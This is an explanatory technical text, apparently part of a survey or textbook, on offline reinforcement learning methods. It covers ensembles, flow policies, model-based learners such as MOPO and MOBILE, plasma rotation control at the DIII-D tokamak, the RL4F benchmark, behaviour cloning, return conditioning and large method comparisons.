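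The method fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer. If the standard deviation for C were 1 instead of 3, it would take several thousand networks to bring C below B. The diversity term is meant to reduce such agreement. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks for the simulated hopping robot, whereas EDAC needed fewer than 50 and did marginally better. On batches that recorded a learner's whole training, SAC-N needed five or fewer.

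Those numbers help explain why earlier ensembles had performed poorly. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a policy to choose the actions whose value estimates varied least across 4 or 10 networks. The value estimates were stable, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions. Kumar and colleagues used 20 networks and still overestimated values by thousands. Small ensembles evidently work better on varied data than on the narrow logs of a single controller. When an ensemble works, it has an advantage over CQL because it can permit an unrecorded action if the networks give similar estimates of its value.

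### Several good actions at once: diffusion and flow policies

A cooling unit can hold the same temperature with a fast fan and a nearly closed water valve, or with a slow fan and an open valve. If each combination makes up half the log, the squared penalty in TD3+BC pulls the actor towards a medium fan speed and a half-open valve, which may work worse than either recorded combination. An actor that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution has the same problem.

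Diffusion and flow policies can represent both options. They turn random noise into an action over several passes through a network, so different noise can lead to different recorded solutions. Imitation alone can train such a policy, but the policy would copy bad actions along with good ones, so the learner also needs Q-values.

A simple way to use these generative models is to generate many actions and keep the one with the highest Q-value, as BCQ does. If generating each action takes ten passes through the network, choosing among 32 candidates takes 320 passes per decision. The alternative is to train the policy to raise the Q-value directly, but this requires propagating gradients back through every pass, which is slow and can be unstable.

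Flow Q-learning, which Park, Li and Levine introduced in 2025, avoids both costs with a second policy:

1. Train a flow policy to imitate the log, without using Q-values.
2. Train a one-pass policy π to maximise Q(s, π(s, z)) − α(π(s, z) − f(s, z))², where f(s, z) is the action that the flow policy produces from the same noise z.
3. Train the critic as usual, with next actions from the one-pass policy.

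The penalty compares each action with a single imitated action instead of the average, so the policy can keep both ways of cooling the room. As in TD3+BC, one weight, α, controls how closely the policy follows the recorded data, but here a larger α makes it follow the data more closely. Training requires an extra network and several passes to produce each imitated action, but the finished controller needs only one pass to choose an action.

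Its successors change different parts of this method. Q-chunking, also from 2025, plans a short sequence of actions at a time. This carries rewards back over several steps in one update, but makes the controller slower to react within a sequence. Q-learning with adjoint matching, from 2026, keeps the multi-pass policy and gives each pass its own training target, which removes the unstable chain of corrections.

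A more flexible policy does not correct a bad critic, and may be more likely to choose actions the critic overrates. The maze scores of Diff-QL, which uses a flexible diffusion policy, collapsed in Yue and colleagues' retest. The extra computation makes most sense when the log contains several distinct solutions, which an engineer can check by plotting the recorded actions for similar states.

### Too little caution and too much

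Every setting in these methods moves the learner between the same two extremes. With too little caution, overestimation returns. With too much, the learner reproduces the behaviour policy at far greater expense than behaviour cloning. The warning signs of overestimation have counterparts for excessive caution, and training logs can reveal both:

| What to record during training | Too little caution | Too much caution |
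|---|---|---|
| Q-values in recorded states | Climb far above the returns in the log | Stay near the log's average return, or well below it |
| Highest Q-value among random actions, minus that of the recorded action | Positive and growing | Strongly negative everywhere |
| Distance between chosen and recorded actions | Grows, with many actions at their limits | No larger than for a behaviour clone |
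| IQL's imitation weights | Nearly all the weight on a few rows | Almost equal for all rows |

Kumar and colleagues tracked the second quantity on expert recordings of the hopping robot. With BEAR, an earlier method that constrains the policy but not the Q-values, the quantity was positive and kept rising, and the policy eventually deteriorated. With CQL, it was generally negative, and the policy did not deteriorate in this way.

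IQL's weights are worth monitoring because they grow exponentially with the advantage. Kostrikov and colleagues capped them at 100, so with β = 10, any row with an advantage above 0.46 gets the maximum weight. If only 50 rows in 10,000 reach the cap and the rest have weights near zero, the policy is effectively learning from 50 examples.

Signs of excessive caution are harder to interpret, because a learner should stay close to a behaviour policy that is already good. In states where the log contains several actions with clearly different results, a policy is too cautious if it still copies their frequencies or prefers the common action to a better one, as CQL did at α = 5. If loosening the setting moves the policy towards the better recorded actions while the Q-values stay within the range of logged returns, the setting can be loosened further.

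A policy can also be unreliable even when its average score is good. Fujimoto and Gu ran ten test episodes with each finished policy and found that the worst episode often scored far below the average, for every batch method they tried. Policies trained online varied much less. They suspect that batch-trained policies sometimes drift into states that the data do not cover, where none of these penalties can guide the policy's actions.

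The right amount of caution differs between datasets, and many papers tune it separately for each. Jackson and colleagues argue that this amounts to proposing a different method for every task. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, and they found no existing method that performs well on all datasets. A team with one log and no simulator should therefore be wary of a published score that depends on a setting tuned for that task.

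## Learning a model of the system and training inside it

The methods so far estimate the long-run value of an action directly from the recorded data. Another approach is to learn how the system responds to actions and then simulate the long-run consequences. An engineer fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and an ordinary trial-and-error learner then practises inside it. The learner can try actions that are not in the data, but the predicted results may be wrong.

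*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why a model may generalise better than Q-values. Every row helps to train the model, even if the reward is almost always zero, and the training targets are recorded measurements instead of the learner's own estimates. The same model can also serve a new task. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. Under the new reward, their policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 1,070 for the best model-free method (one without a dynamics model). In a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. The gain was much smaller there: their policy scored 2,531 and the best model-free method scored 2,333.

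### From a log to imagined episodes

Most methods of this kind share one procedure:

1. Train several neural networks, each on a different random resample of the batch. Each network predicts the average next state and reward, and a standard deviation for both.
2. Start an imagined episode, called a rollout, from a recorded state.
3. Let the current policy choose an action, draw the next state from one network's prediction, and feed that state back in. Do this for k steps.
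4. Mix the imagined rows with recorded ones and update the policy on them with an online algorithm such as SAC.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

The group of networks, or ensemble, separates noise in the system from ignorance in the model. Suppose five networks predict the next temperature of the cooling unit's aisle, which is now at 24 °C:

| Fan | Five predicted averages | Standard deviation that each network predicts | Standard deviation between the five averages |
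|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.9, 25.0, 25.0, 25.0, 25.1 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.06 °C |
| Off | 26, 28, 30, 31, 35 °C | 0.5 °C | 3.0 °C |

The third column is noise, which remains however much data the engineer collects. The last column measures ignorance. It is large for the switched-off fan because the log contains no such rows, and a few of them would remove most of it. The two combine as

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted averages

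which gives about 0.25 for the 60% setting and 9.45 for the switched-off fan. Papers call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Small errors add up because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) bounds the effect on the return by 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and α is the largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single step. With R = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 198, almost the whole range of possible returns (−100 to 100). Most methods therefore stop their rollouts after a few steps.

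### How a policy exploits the model's errors

Suppose the cooling example also has a penalty of 100 for every step that begins above 27 °C. One of the five networks predicts only 26 °C with the fan off. If the learner trained in that network alone, and the network kept predicting 26 °C, switching off the fan would save energy without incurring a penalty, but on the real unit it would overheat the servers. The learner runs thousands of simulated trials to find the highest reward, so it is likely to find such an error if there is one. Learning a policy that relies on such an error is called model exploitation.

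Drawing a network at random for each rollout gives some protection. The other four networks predict temperatures above 27 °C, so switching off the fan incurs an average penalty of 80 per step, which far outweighs the energy saved. But if all five networks made the same mistake, the policy would still switch off the fan.

Kidambi and colleagues compared their method with a learner that trained in a model without any safeguard. This learner often did as well as the best model-free methods of the time, but on three of the four simulated robots its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. The returns predicted by the model may not fall when the real returns do, so they may not reveal the drop.

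### Penalising uncertainty: MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

penalised reward = r − λu(s, a)

The justification starts from an exact relation. A policy's return in the model exceeds its real return by γ times the total amount by which the model overrates the next states along the way. If λu is at least as large as this overrating at every step, the penalised return is never higher than the real one. For the policy that maximises the penalised return, Yu and colleagues prove that

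real return ≥ real return of any other policy − 2λ × (total u along that policy's imagined path)

This is the same guarantee as for pessimism based on counts, with model uncertainty in place of the count penalties.

The theory's value for λ is very cautious. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities would cancel the reward for a whole step. In practice users tune λ, and u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. In the cooling example, u would be 0.5 °C for both fan settings, so MOPO would penalise the switched-off fan no more than the familiar 60% setting. Real networks often predict more noise in unfamiliar regions, but this isn't guaranteed. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline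 reinforcement learning* (2024) notes, Yu and colleagues tried only this measure, and later researchers tested others within MOPO.

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) uses the disagreement between networks instead. It computes the largest distance between any two predictions,

disagreement(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

where fᵢ is the average next state that network i predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the imagined episode moves to a HALT state, which it never leaves and where every step earns −κ. The largest distance is 0.2 °C for the 60% setting and 9 °C for the switched-off fan. With a threshold of 1 °C, κ = 100 and γ = 0.9, switching off the fan therefore adds −900 to the return.

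MOReL's fixed threshold rules out even a short detour through unknown states, whereas a MOPO policy can take a few penalties and return to familiar states. The return MOReL loses depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. With unlimited data and exact planning, the loss is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the best policy enters that region. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 73 if T is 100 but only 1.3 if T is 500.

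Disagreement about the next state matters only if it changes the value of that state. Suppose half the networks predict 26.9 °C and half predict 27.1 °C. The distance is only 0.2 °C, so MOReL would allow the action, but half of the predictions lead to a penalty of 100. MOBILE (model-Bellman inconsistency penalized offline policy optimization), which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compares the Bellman targets instead:

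target = r + γQ(s′, a′) − β × (standard deviation of r + γQ(s′, a′) across the networks)

With γ = 0.9 and otherwise equal values, the targets in this example differ by 90 and their standard deviation is 45. Sun and colleagues found that this measure was much closer to the true error in the Bellman target than earlier penalties. It still relies on a learned Q-function, which can be wrong. *VIPO* argues that hand-designed uncertainty estimates can be unreliable, and uses feedback from value estimates to improve the model during training.

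### When a better model makes the policy worse

Training a policy inside a model can fail even when the model is perfect. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. MOBILE's score fell from 107 to 17 on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, and from 115 to 8 on one for a walking robot. The result applies equally to MOPO and MOReL, because a perfect model has no uncertainty and all three methods' penalties become zero.

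The short rollouts cause this. Suppose the cooling log covers temperatures up to 25 °C, the aisle can warm by at most 1 °C per step, and rollouts last five steps. An aisle at 30 °C can then appear only at the end of a rollout. The Q-network's estimate of its value enters the target for the previous step, but no row starts from 30 °C, so training never corrects that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy steers towards 30 °C and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

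Two observations support this explanation. In the failing runs, Q-values passed 10 billion even though the imagined rewards were normal, at about 2 to 5 per step, so the model was not predicting impossible rewards. In a small test problem, Sims and colleagues fixed the failure by correcting the values at only 0.4% of the states.

They fix this by using the lowest of several Q-networks' estimates in the target, as EDAC does, which worked with both the learned and the true model. They conclude that uncertainty penalties had helped largely by accident, because models tend to be uncertain about the same distant states. The models in their benchmark are unusually accurate, so model errors may matter more in other tasks. An engineer can also avoid the problem by simulating whole episodes, but then more model error accumulates.

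### Controlling plasma rotation at DIII-D

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) used a learned model to generate whole episodes for a real tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, rotating plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. The plasma's rotation speed varies from the core to the edge, and this profile affects how stable the plasma is and how well it holds heat. Existing controllers regulate only the average speed. Experiments are expensive, and earlier work suggested that physics simulators alone may be too inaccurate to train a controller.

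The team had records of about 18,000 experiments, called shots, from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Each shot had about four seconds of data recorded every 20 milliseconds, or about 200 rows. The team trained 25 networks with a memory of earlier steps, each on its own resample of the shots. They first trained the networks to predict averages, then trained only the part that predicts noise.

The policy sets the gas flow, the microwave heating, and the power and torque of the particle beams that heat and spin the plasma. Its reward is the negative squared difference between the actual and target rotation at 33 points. The targets came from other shots in the same session, so the machine could reach them. Planning each action with the model would require hundreds or thousands of rollouts every 20 milliseconds, but a trained policy needs only one pass through a network.

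Sonker and colleagues trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard online algorithm that improves a policy in small steps using that policy's latest episodes. Here the episodes were imaginary, each generated by one of the 25 networks chosen at random. The team used no uncertainty penalty because they expected a policy that worked in all 25 networks to be robust. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which addresses real robots, combined PPO with a MOPO-style penalty.

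The team compared 13 methods on simulated versions of three past shots, with ten runs for each. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) over the whole profile for eight of them:

| Method | Trains in the learned model? | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 29.50 |
| EDAC | No | 32.07 |
| MOBILE | Yes | 32.99 |
| Imitation | No | 36.48 |
| IQL | No | 54.52 |
| TD3+BC | No | 58.73 |
| CQL | No | 80.79 |
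| MOPO | Yes | 84.63 |

Only PPO, EDAC and MOBILE beat imitation. Sonker and colleagues blame conservative penalties for making the other policies too cautious on a small dataset. That cannot be the whole explanation, because EDAC and MOBILE, which came second and third, also use pessimism. Both were slightly more accurate than PPO near the edge of the plasma.

### How much the comparison proves

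The scores come from the same 25 networks in which PPO trained. The test averaged their predictions at each step instead of drawing one network per episode, but averaging does not remove errors that all the networks share. A policy that exploits such an error scores as well as if the prediction were true. The test therefore does not reward a penalty that would protect the real machine from these errors, and it favours methods without one. EDAC and imitation were also at a disadvantage because they never trained in the test environment.

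The standard errors of 0.46 for PPO and 0.66 for EDAC measure only the variation between repeated runs on three similar shots from one session. They do not include the model's error, so the gap is less secure than it looks.

The evidence from the real machine comes from one shot, number 203022. The policy took over at 1.5 seconds. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, it sharply increased the gas flow and slightly reduced the torque. The rotation fell towards the new target, but an offset persisted. Sonker and colleagues say that the gas alone could not have caused the whole change and suggest that the plasma locked into a new state, so it is unclear how much the policy contributed to the success. At 4.5 seconds the target changed to a profile close to the existing one. Rotation near the core then jumped and later fell back without any action by the controller. The team looked for two common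 kinds of plasma instability but found no clear evidence of either, and the spike remains unexplained.

Some of the offset probably comes from the measurements. The model learned from smooth profiles that analysts reconstruct after a shot, whereas the live controller had to use fast, much noisier estimates. Adding artificial noise during training did not fully prepare the policy for these live estimates, and a model trained on them directly learned poorly. In a simulation of the same shot, with smooth profiles and no equipment delays, the policy followed its targets much more closely.

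The shots also span more than a decade of upgrades to the machine, and repeating an old shot's commands no longer reproduces its result. The ensemble captures only part of this drift. Problems with the microwave heating and the beams during the session added to the difficulty.

In the real shot, a policy trained entirely on records ran on a tokamak and moved several controls in a sensible direction. The team reports no real shot with EDAC or any other method, so the result doesn't show whether PPO would beat EDAC there.

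### RL4F, a benchmark for fusion control

In June 2026, Bao, Sonker and colleagues turned this work into a public benchmark called RL4F, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*. They released the reference dynamics models, synthetic datasets and code. The tasks are to control the rotation, density, temperature and pressure profiles with the same four controls.

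The team made the data by replaying the recorded control settings of 5,882 shots through the reference ensemble and storing the predicted plasma states, 945,828 steps in all. Learners train on 5,282 of these synthetic shots, with 300 more for tuning and another 300 for the final test, which uses ten runs each. Methods that need a dynamics model must fit their own to the synthetic data, a clear improvement on the earlier comparison, where they trained in the test environment. The table shows the average RMSE for eight of the twelve methods. COMBO adds a CQL-style penalty to training in a model, and RAMBO trains the model adversarially against the policy.

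| Method | Rotation | Density | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 8.03 | 1.583 | 0.655 | 5,358 |
| COMBO | 8.09 | 0.691 | 0.264 | 6,096 |
| MOPO | 8.66 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 5,199 |
| PPO | 9.36 | 0.733 | 0.240 | 6,333 |
| EDAC | 13.30 | 1.037 | 0.507 | 6,017 |
| CQL | 13.58 | 0.865 | 0.362 | 6,162 |
| Imitation | 17.76 | 0.860 | 0.323 | 8,775 |
| MOBILE | 26.86 | 1.184 | 0.408 | 6,855 |

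The ranking on rotation contradicts the one in the DIII-D study. MOPO moved from second-last to third, while MOBILE moved from third to last. The cause is unclear because the data, test shots and settings all differ. Neither table is a safe basis for choosing a method for another machine. Imitation did better than five of the eleven other methods on both density and temperature, although Bao and colleagues conclude that batch RL clearly beat it on every task.

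The synthetic plasma is also easier to predict than the real one. Bao and colleagues measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. For the four numbers that summarise the rotation profile, the reference ensemble scored between 0.30 and 0.45 on held-out real shots, while models trained on the synthetic data scored between 0.81 and 0.91. One reason is that each synthetic state averages 25 random draws, one from each network, which reduces the predicted noise to about a fifth. Such data suit methods that learn a model, so their lead in RL4F may overstate their advantage on a real tokamak.

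All the data come from one tokamak, DIII-D. Bao and colleagues say it is unknown whether the model or the ranking of methods would transfer to another tokamak. They do not regard a good score as a substitute for tests on a real device.

### When a model is worth learning

A dynamics model is most useful when the next state is easier to predict than the long-run return. This is often true of machines that record all the important variables and respond smoothly to their controls. A model also helps when rewards are rare, or when the task differs from the one in the log, as in the jumping experiment. Engineers can also reuse the same model each time they change the reward.

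The log needs varied actions. In Yu and colleagues' original tests, MOPO did best on recordings of a learner's whole training. On data from a single half-trained policy for a walking robot, it scored 18, while the best model-free method scored 81. Later work narrowed this gap. Sims and colleagues list a score of 84 for MOPO on a newer version of that dataset. Averaged over the 12 datasets in their comparison, MOBILE scores 80, EDAC 76, MOPO 70 and CQL 62. Using a model therefore improves only slightly on the best model-free method, EDAC, even where the system is easy to predict.

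Before training a policy, an engineer should test the model on whole episodes it has not seen, feeding its predictions back in for as many steps as the policy must plan ahead. For the cooling unit, this might mean predicting an hour of temperatures from the first reading and the recorded fan speeds. If the model does no better than a forecast of constant temperature, there is little point in training a policy in it.

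A model that predicts the recorded data well may still be wrong about new actions. The engineer can also compare how much the networks disagree on the new policy's simulated episodes with how much they disagree on recorded ones. If disagreement is much higher on the simulated episodes, the policy's expected gains depend on unreliable predictions. A small increase is only weak evidence that the predictions are sound, since the networks may share an error.

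A model is a poor choice when important causes are missing from the data, when people react to the policy in ways the log does not contain, or when the old controller hardly varied its actions. Known physics can sometimes supply part of the missing information. Otherwise, a model-free method or imitation is a better starting point and is usually faster to train. On Bao and colleagues' hardware, imitation took 43 minutes and IQL 1.8 hours, compared with 11 hours for MOPO and more than a day for COMBO. All of these runs cost little compared with a tokamak experiment, so a fusion team can try both approaches, but it still has to decide which policy to test in the next real shot.

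## Imitating the better actions, and choosing among methods

Behaviour cloning needs neither Q-values nor a dynamics model, yet it did better than several more elaborate methods in the fusion comparisons. Related methods are nearly as simple but favour imitating the better decisions in the log.

### Copying every recorded action

A clone learns by minimising

−Σ log π(a | s)

over the rows of the batch, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. If the log has the fan at 80% in eight of ten visits to 24 °C and at 60% in the other two, the loss is lowest when the policy uses the same proportions. The rewards play no part.

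The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any study. If a more complex method cannot beat the clone, the batch may contain too little information to do better, or the method may have overfitted its value estimates.

A clone can predict the recorded actions well and still fail on the real system. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the clone itself reaches. Suppose a clone makes a wrong move once in 1,000 steps, and each mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the episode. On average it is then lost for about 5 steps of a 100-step episode and 19 steps of a 200-step one, so doubling the episode length almost quadruples the number of lost steps.

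According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), behavioral cloning needs on the order of H²/ε expert episodes in the worst case, where H is the number of steps (the horizon) and ε is the permitted loss. Imitation methods that interact with the system during training can need only on the order of H/ε. However, *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that later work by Foster and others obtained bounds for cloning that do not grow with the horizon, so a long horizon alone is not a reason to reject cloning.

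Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) reduces accumulated error by predicting several actions at a time with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. If the policy carries out four actions per prediction, it makes five decisions in a 20-step episode instead of 20, so it has fewer chances to drift away from the demonstrations. Like Q-chunking, ACT reacts more slowly to unexpected events.

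### Copying good episodes or asking for a high return

Filtered cloning ranks the episodes by return and imitates only the best. With 1,000 episodes and a cutoff at the top 10%, the clone trains on 100 of them. This removes many bad decisions, but it also discards every good decision in the other 900 episodes.

Return conditioning keeps all the episodes and tells the network how each one turned out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave a transformer the recent states and actions together with the return still to come. The general procedure is:

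1. For each recorded step, add up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode.
2. Train a network to predict the recorded action from the state and this sum.
3. On the live system, enter a high target return and take the action that the network predicts.
4. Subtract the reward received from the target, and repeat from step 3.

The transformer turned out to be unnecessary in many tasks. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) matched its results with an ordinary two-layer network, though the network had to be larger than usual, presumably because it must represent bad behaviour as well as good. *RvS* also replaced the target return with a target state. On the AntMaze tasks, giving the network the goal's location worked better than any value-learning method in the paper's comparison, which did not include IQL. To use a target state, an engineer must know in advance which state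 to aim for. *RvS* was comparatively weak on recordings of random behaviour.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived what such a policy learns from unlimited data. If b(a | s) is the behaviour policy and g the requested return, the result is

π(a | s, g) = b(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

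The policy favours actions that often preceded the requested return g, which are not always the actions with the highest average return. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. If a user asks for a return of 1, the policy always chooses the second action, which earns 0.1 on average.

Asking for 0.9 would solve that problem, but sometimes no requested return works. Suppose the good action has a 90% chance of earning 1 and the bad one has a 10% chance, and the old controller chose the bad action nine times out of ten. Half of the successes in the log then came from the bad action, because it was tried nine times as often. A policy asked for 1 picks each action half the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. Filtered cloning fails in the same way because it imitates the same lucky episodes. Q-learning would compare the averages and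 choose the good action.

Both methods therefore suit systems in which an action nearly always has the same result. For rewards between 0 and 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a suitable target keeps the loss below

ε (1/α + 3) H²

Here ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the share of episodes that achieve the target return. If episodes last 20 steps, 1% of them reach the target, and one step in 10,000 departs from its usual outcome, the bound is 4.1 out of a possible 20. If one step in 1,000 does, the bound exceeds 20 and so guarantees nothing.

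### What whole episodes miss

Good decisions are often scattered across episodes that went badly overall. Suppose a batch contains three records:

| Record | Return |
|---|---|
| A → B → failure | 0 |
| C → B → goal | 1 |
| A → D | 0.5 |

The best record that starts from A leads to D, so a learner that imitates it gets a return of 0.5. A user could set a return-conditioned policy's target return to 1, but no record from A achieved that, so the network would have to extrapolate.

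Value learning joins the useful halves of two records, which researchers call *stitching*. At B, moving towards the goal is worth 1 and moving towards failure is worth 0, so the best value at B is 1. Without discounting, moving from A to B is therefore also worth 1, compared with 0.5 for moving from A to D. The policy goes from A to B to the goal, although no record contains that whole route.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching with a simulated point that moves around a wall. In the easier dataset, copying the usual first moves led to a place from which other episodes showed the way to the goal. The two-layer network did almost as well there as value learning, but Decision Transformer failed completely because it also takes the history as input, and every recorded episode with that history had continued past the turning. When the researchers added episodes that headed the wrong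 way from the start, the two-layer network failed too. TD3+BC also did poorly, so a method that learns values does not always stitch well in practice. *QHyer* (2026) shows the same contrast in the medium-sized AntMaze, where Decision Transformer went into the wrong area and IQL joined the segments.

The data may contain every step of a good route even when complete good episodes are exponentially rare. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first choice leads to one of two branches. The best action earns 1 per step in the better branch, but the old policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse branch, the best action earns 0.5, and the old policy takes it half the time. A return of 5 requires five good actions in the better branch, which has a chance of one in 100,000, or ten in the worse branch, which has a chance of about one in 1,000. Imitating episodes with a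 return of 5 therefore favours the worse branch. With a horizon of 20, only returns above 10 identify the better branch, and at most one episode in ten billion achieves them. Value learning doesn't need a complete successful episode, but it does need enough examples of each step.

Stitching is valid only if B is the same state in both records. If the robot from A arrives with a nearly empty battery and the log omits the battery level, the joined route may fail. The network also has to identify which states are similar enough to connect.

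Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied stitching with programs that moved boxes around a grid. In one test, the programs practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Bellman updates helped somewhat, but methods that learned from complete returns could also stitch. Enlarging the network made more difference than changing the update. All methods got worse quickly as the number of boxes grew. The programs collected their own data during training, so the results are only indirect evidence about fixed batches.

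Another option is to build the missing episodes explicitly. *ASTRO* (2025) uses a dynamics model to generate connections between promising segments, then adds the joined episodes to the batch. This raised the average score of several batch methods by 9.7 points, or 33%.

### Weighting and labelling individual actions

Advantage weighting weights each action separately, so it can learn from a good move in a failed episode. It trains a clone with each action weighted by exp(β × advantage), as IQL does for its policy. In the three-record example, suppose the learner has already learned that A and B are both worth 1. The move from A to D then has an advantage of −0.5, the move from B to failure has −1, and the two good moves have 0. At β = 0 the policy is a plain clone, and its average return from A is 0.5. The average rises to 0.87 at β = 3 and almost 1 at β = 10.

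The result depends on which values the learner uses. If it only evaluates the old behaviour, B is worth 0.5, because one of its two recorded continuations succeeded and the other failed. Moving to B and moving to D then look equally good. In a second round, the learner evaluates the improved policy, under which B is worth 1, and this breaks the tie. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) that several rounds can do much better than one when the old policy was poor and the horizon is long.

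Advantage weights can also improve methods that already use a critic to train the policy. Jackson and colleagues replaced the imitation penalty in ReBRAC's actor with an advantage-weighted one and called the result TD3-AWR. On six of nine datasets, TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC at every number of test episodes, and on seven it did the same against IQL.

With advantage conditioning, the network receives a label for each action instead of a weight. *ExToken* (2026) describes the procedure used in RECAP, a training method for robots:

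1. Train a value function on the recorded episodes.
2. Use it to estimate each action's advantage, and label the action as good or bad.
3. Train one policy to predict the recorded actions both with and without the label.
4. On the robot, supply the "good" label.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a version of RECAP gives the positive label to the 30% of video frames with the highest advantages, measured over the next 30 frames. Suppose the old policy chose one action 20% of the time, and 90% of those choices earned the positive label, compared with 15% of its other choices. Positive labels then make up 0.18 + 0.12 = 30% of the data, and when given the positive label, the trained policy chooses that action 0.18 / 0.30 = 60% of the time. The bad actions stay in the training data, so the network can still learn from them how the task looks and moves. The robot policy in *π*0.6* (2025)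 learned to make espresso and fold laundry this way, with new trials between rounds of training.

### When value learning beats imitation

Kumar and colleagues compare cloning with pessimistic value learning when an episode's total return cannot exceed 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the loss are

cloning: (C⋆ − 1)H/2 + SH/N

pessimistic value learning: √(C⋆SH/N) + C⋆SH/N

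C⋆ is the coverage coefficient, S the number of states and N the number of rows. With 100 states, a horizon of 20, a million rows and perfect records (C⋆ = 1), the bound on the loss is 0.002 for cloning and 0.047 for value learning. At C⋆ = 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.102, while value learning's hardly changes. Slightly imperfect records can thus remove cloning's advantage, although these are upper limits and the actual losses may rank differently.

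Value learning can also help with expert data if only a few moments are critical. A robot arm may approach an object in many ways but must grasp it precisely. Value learning can use rewards to learn that most approaches are acceptable, whereas behavioral cloning trains the policy to reproduce each one in the data.

Kumar and colleagues found that imperfect data could even be preferable. They trained CQL and cloning on equal amounts of data for three simulated robot-arm tasks, using either a scripted expert or a noisier version of it that sometimes failed. The table gives success rates:

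| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

The noisy records show what happens after a mistake and how to recover. The CQL scores depend on tuning, although the tuning used only signals from training. Without tuning, CQL did about as well as behavioral cloning on expert data, or worse.

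Results with human demonstrations are less favourable to value learning. *Physical AI* cites a study of six batch methods on robot manipulation, in which imitation solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods could not. Which method does better may depend on the amount of data. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests with a simulated hand that turns a pen, Decision Transformer beat value learning on 25 human demonstrations, but value learning did well again with 5,000 episodes from a trained policy.

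### JumpStart's 160,000 policies

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods. The team trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. The earlier studies they list covered at most 6,750 policies each. Half of the datasets are for continuous control tasks, such as walking robots, mazes and a robotic hand, and the other half are for Atari games. The team ran all ten algorithms on the continuous tasks but only five on Atari, which excluded ACT, IQL and ReBRAC.

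A score of 0 means random behaviour and a score of 1 means the average return in the batch. Omi and colleagues summarise the scores in two ways. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of them. The optimality gap averages each score's shortfall from 1:

gap = average of max(1 − score, 0)

ACT ranked first in continuous control on both measures, and CQL ranked last. On Atari, filtered cloning led with an interquartile mean of 0.99, followed by plain cloning at 0.95, CQL at 0.91, Decision Transformer at 0.84 and BCQ at 0.05. Omi and colleagues also ran the original CQL code on most of the continuous tasks and got similar results, so a programming error is unlikely to explain its low rank.

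The leader in continuous control changed with the source of the records:

| Who or what produced the records | Datasets | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted controllers | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
| A planner combined with a trained policy | 6 | ACT |
| Clones, at least in part | 4 | Decision Transformer |

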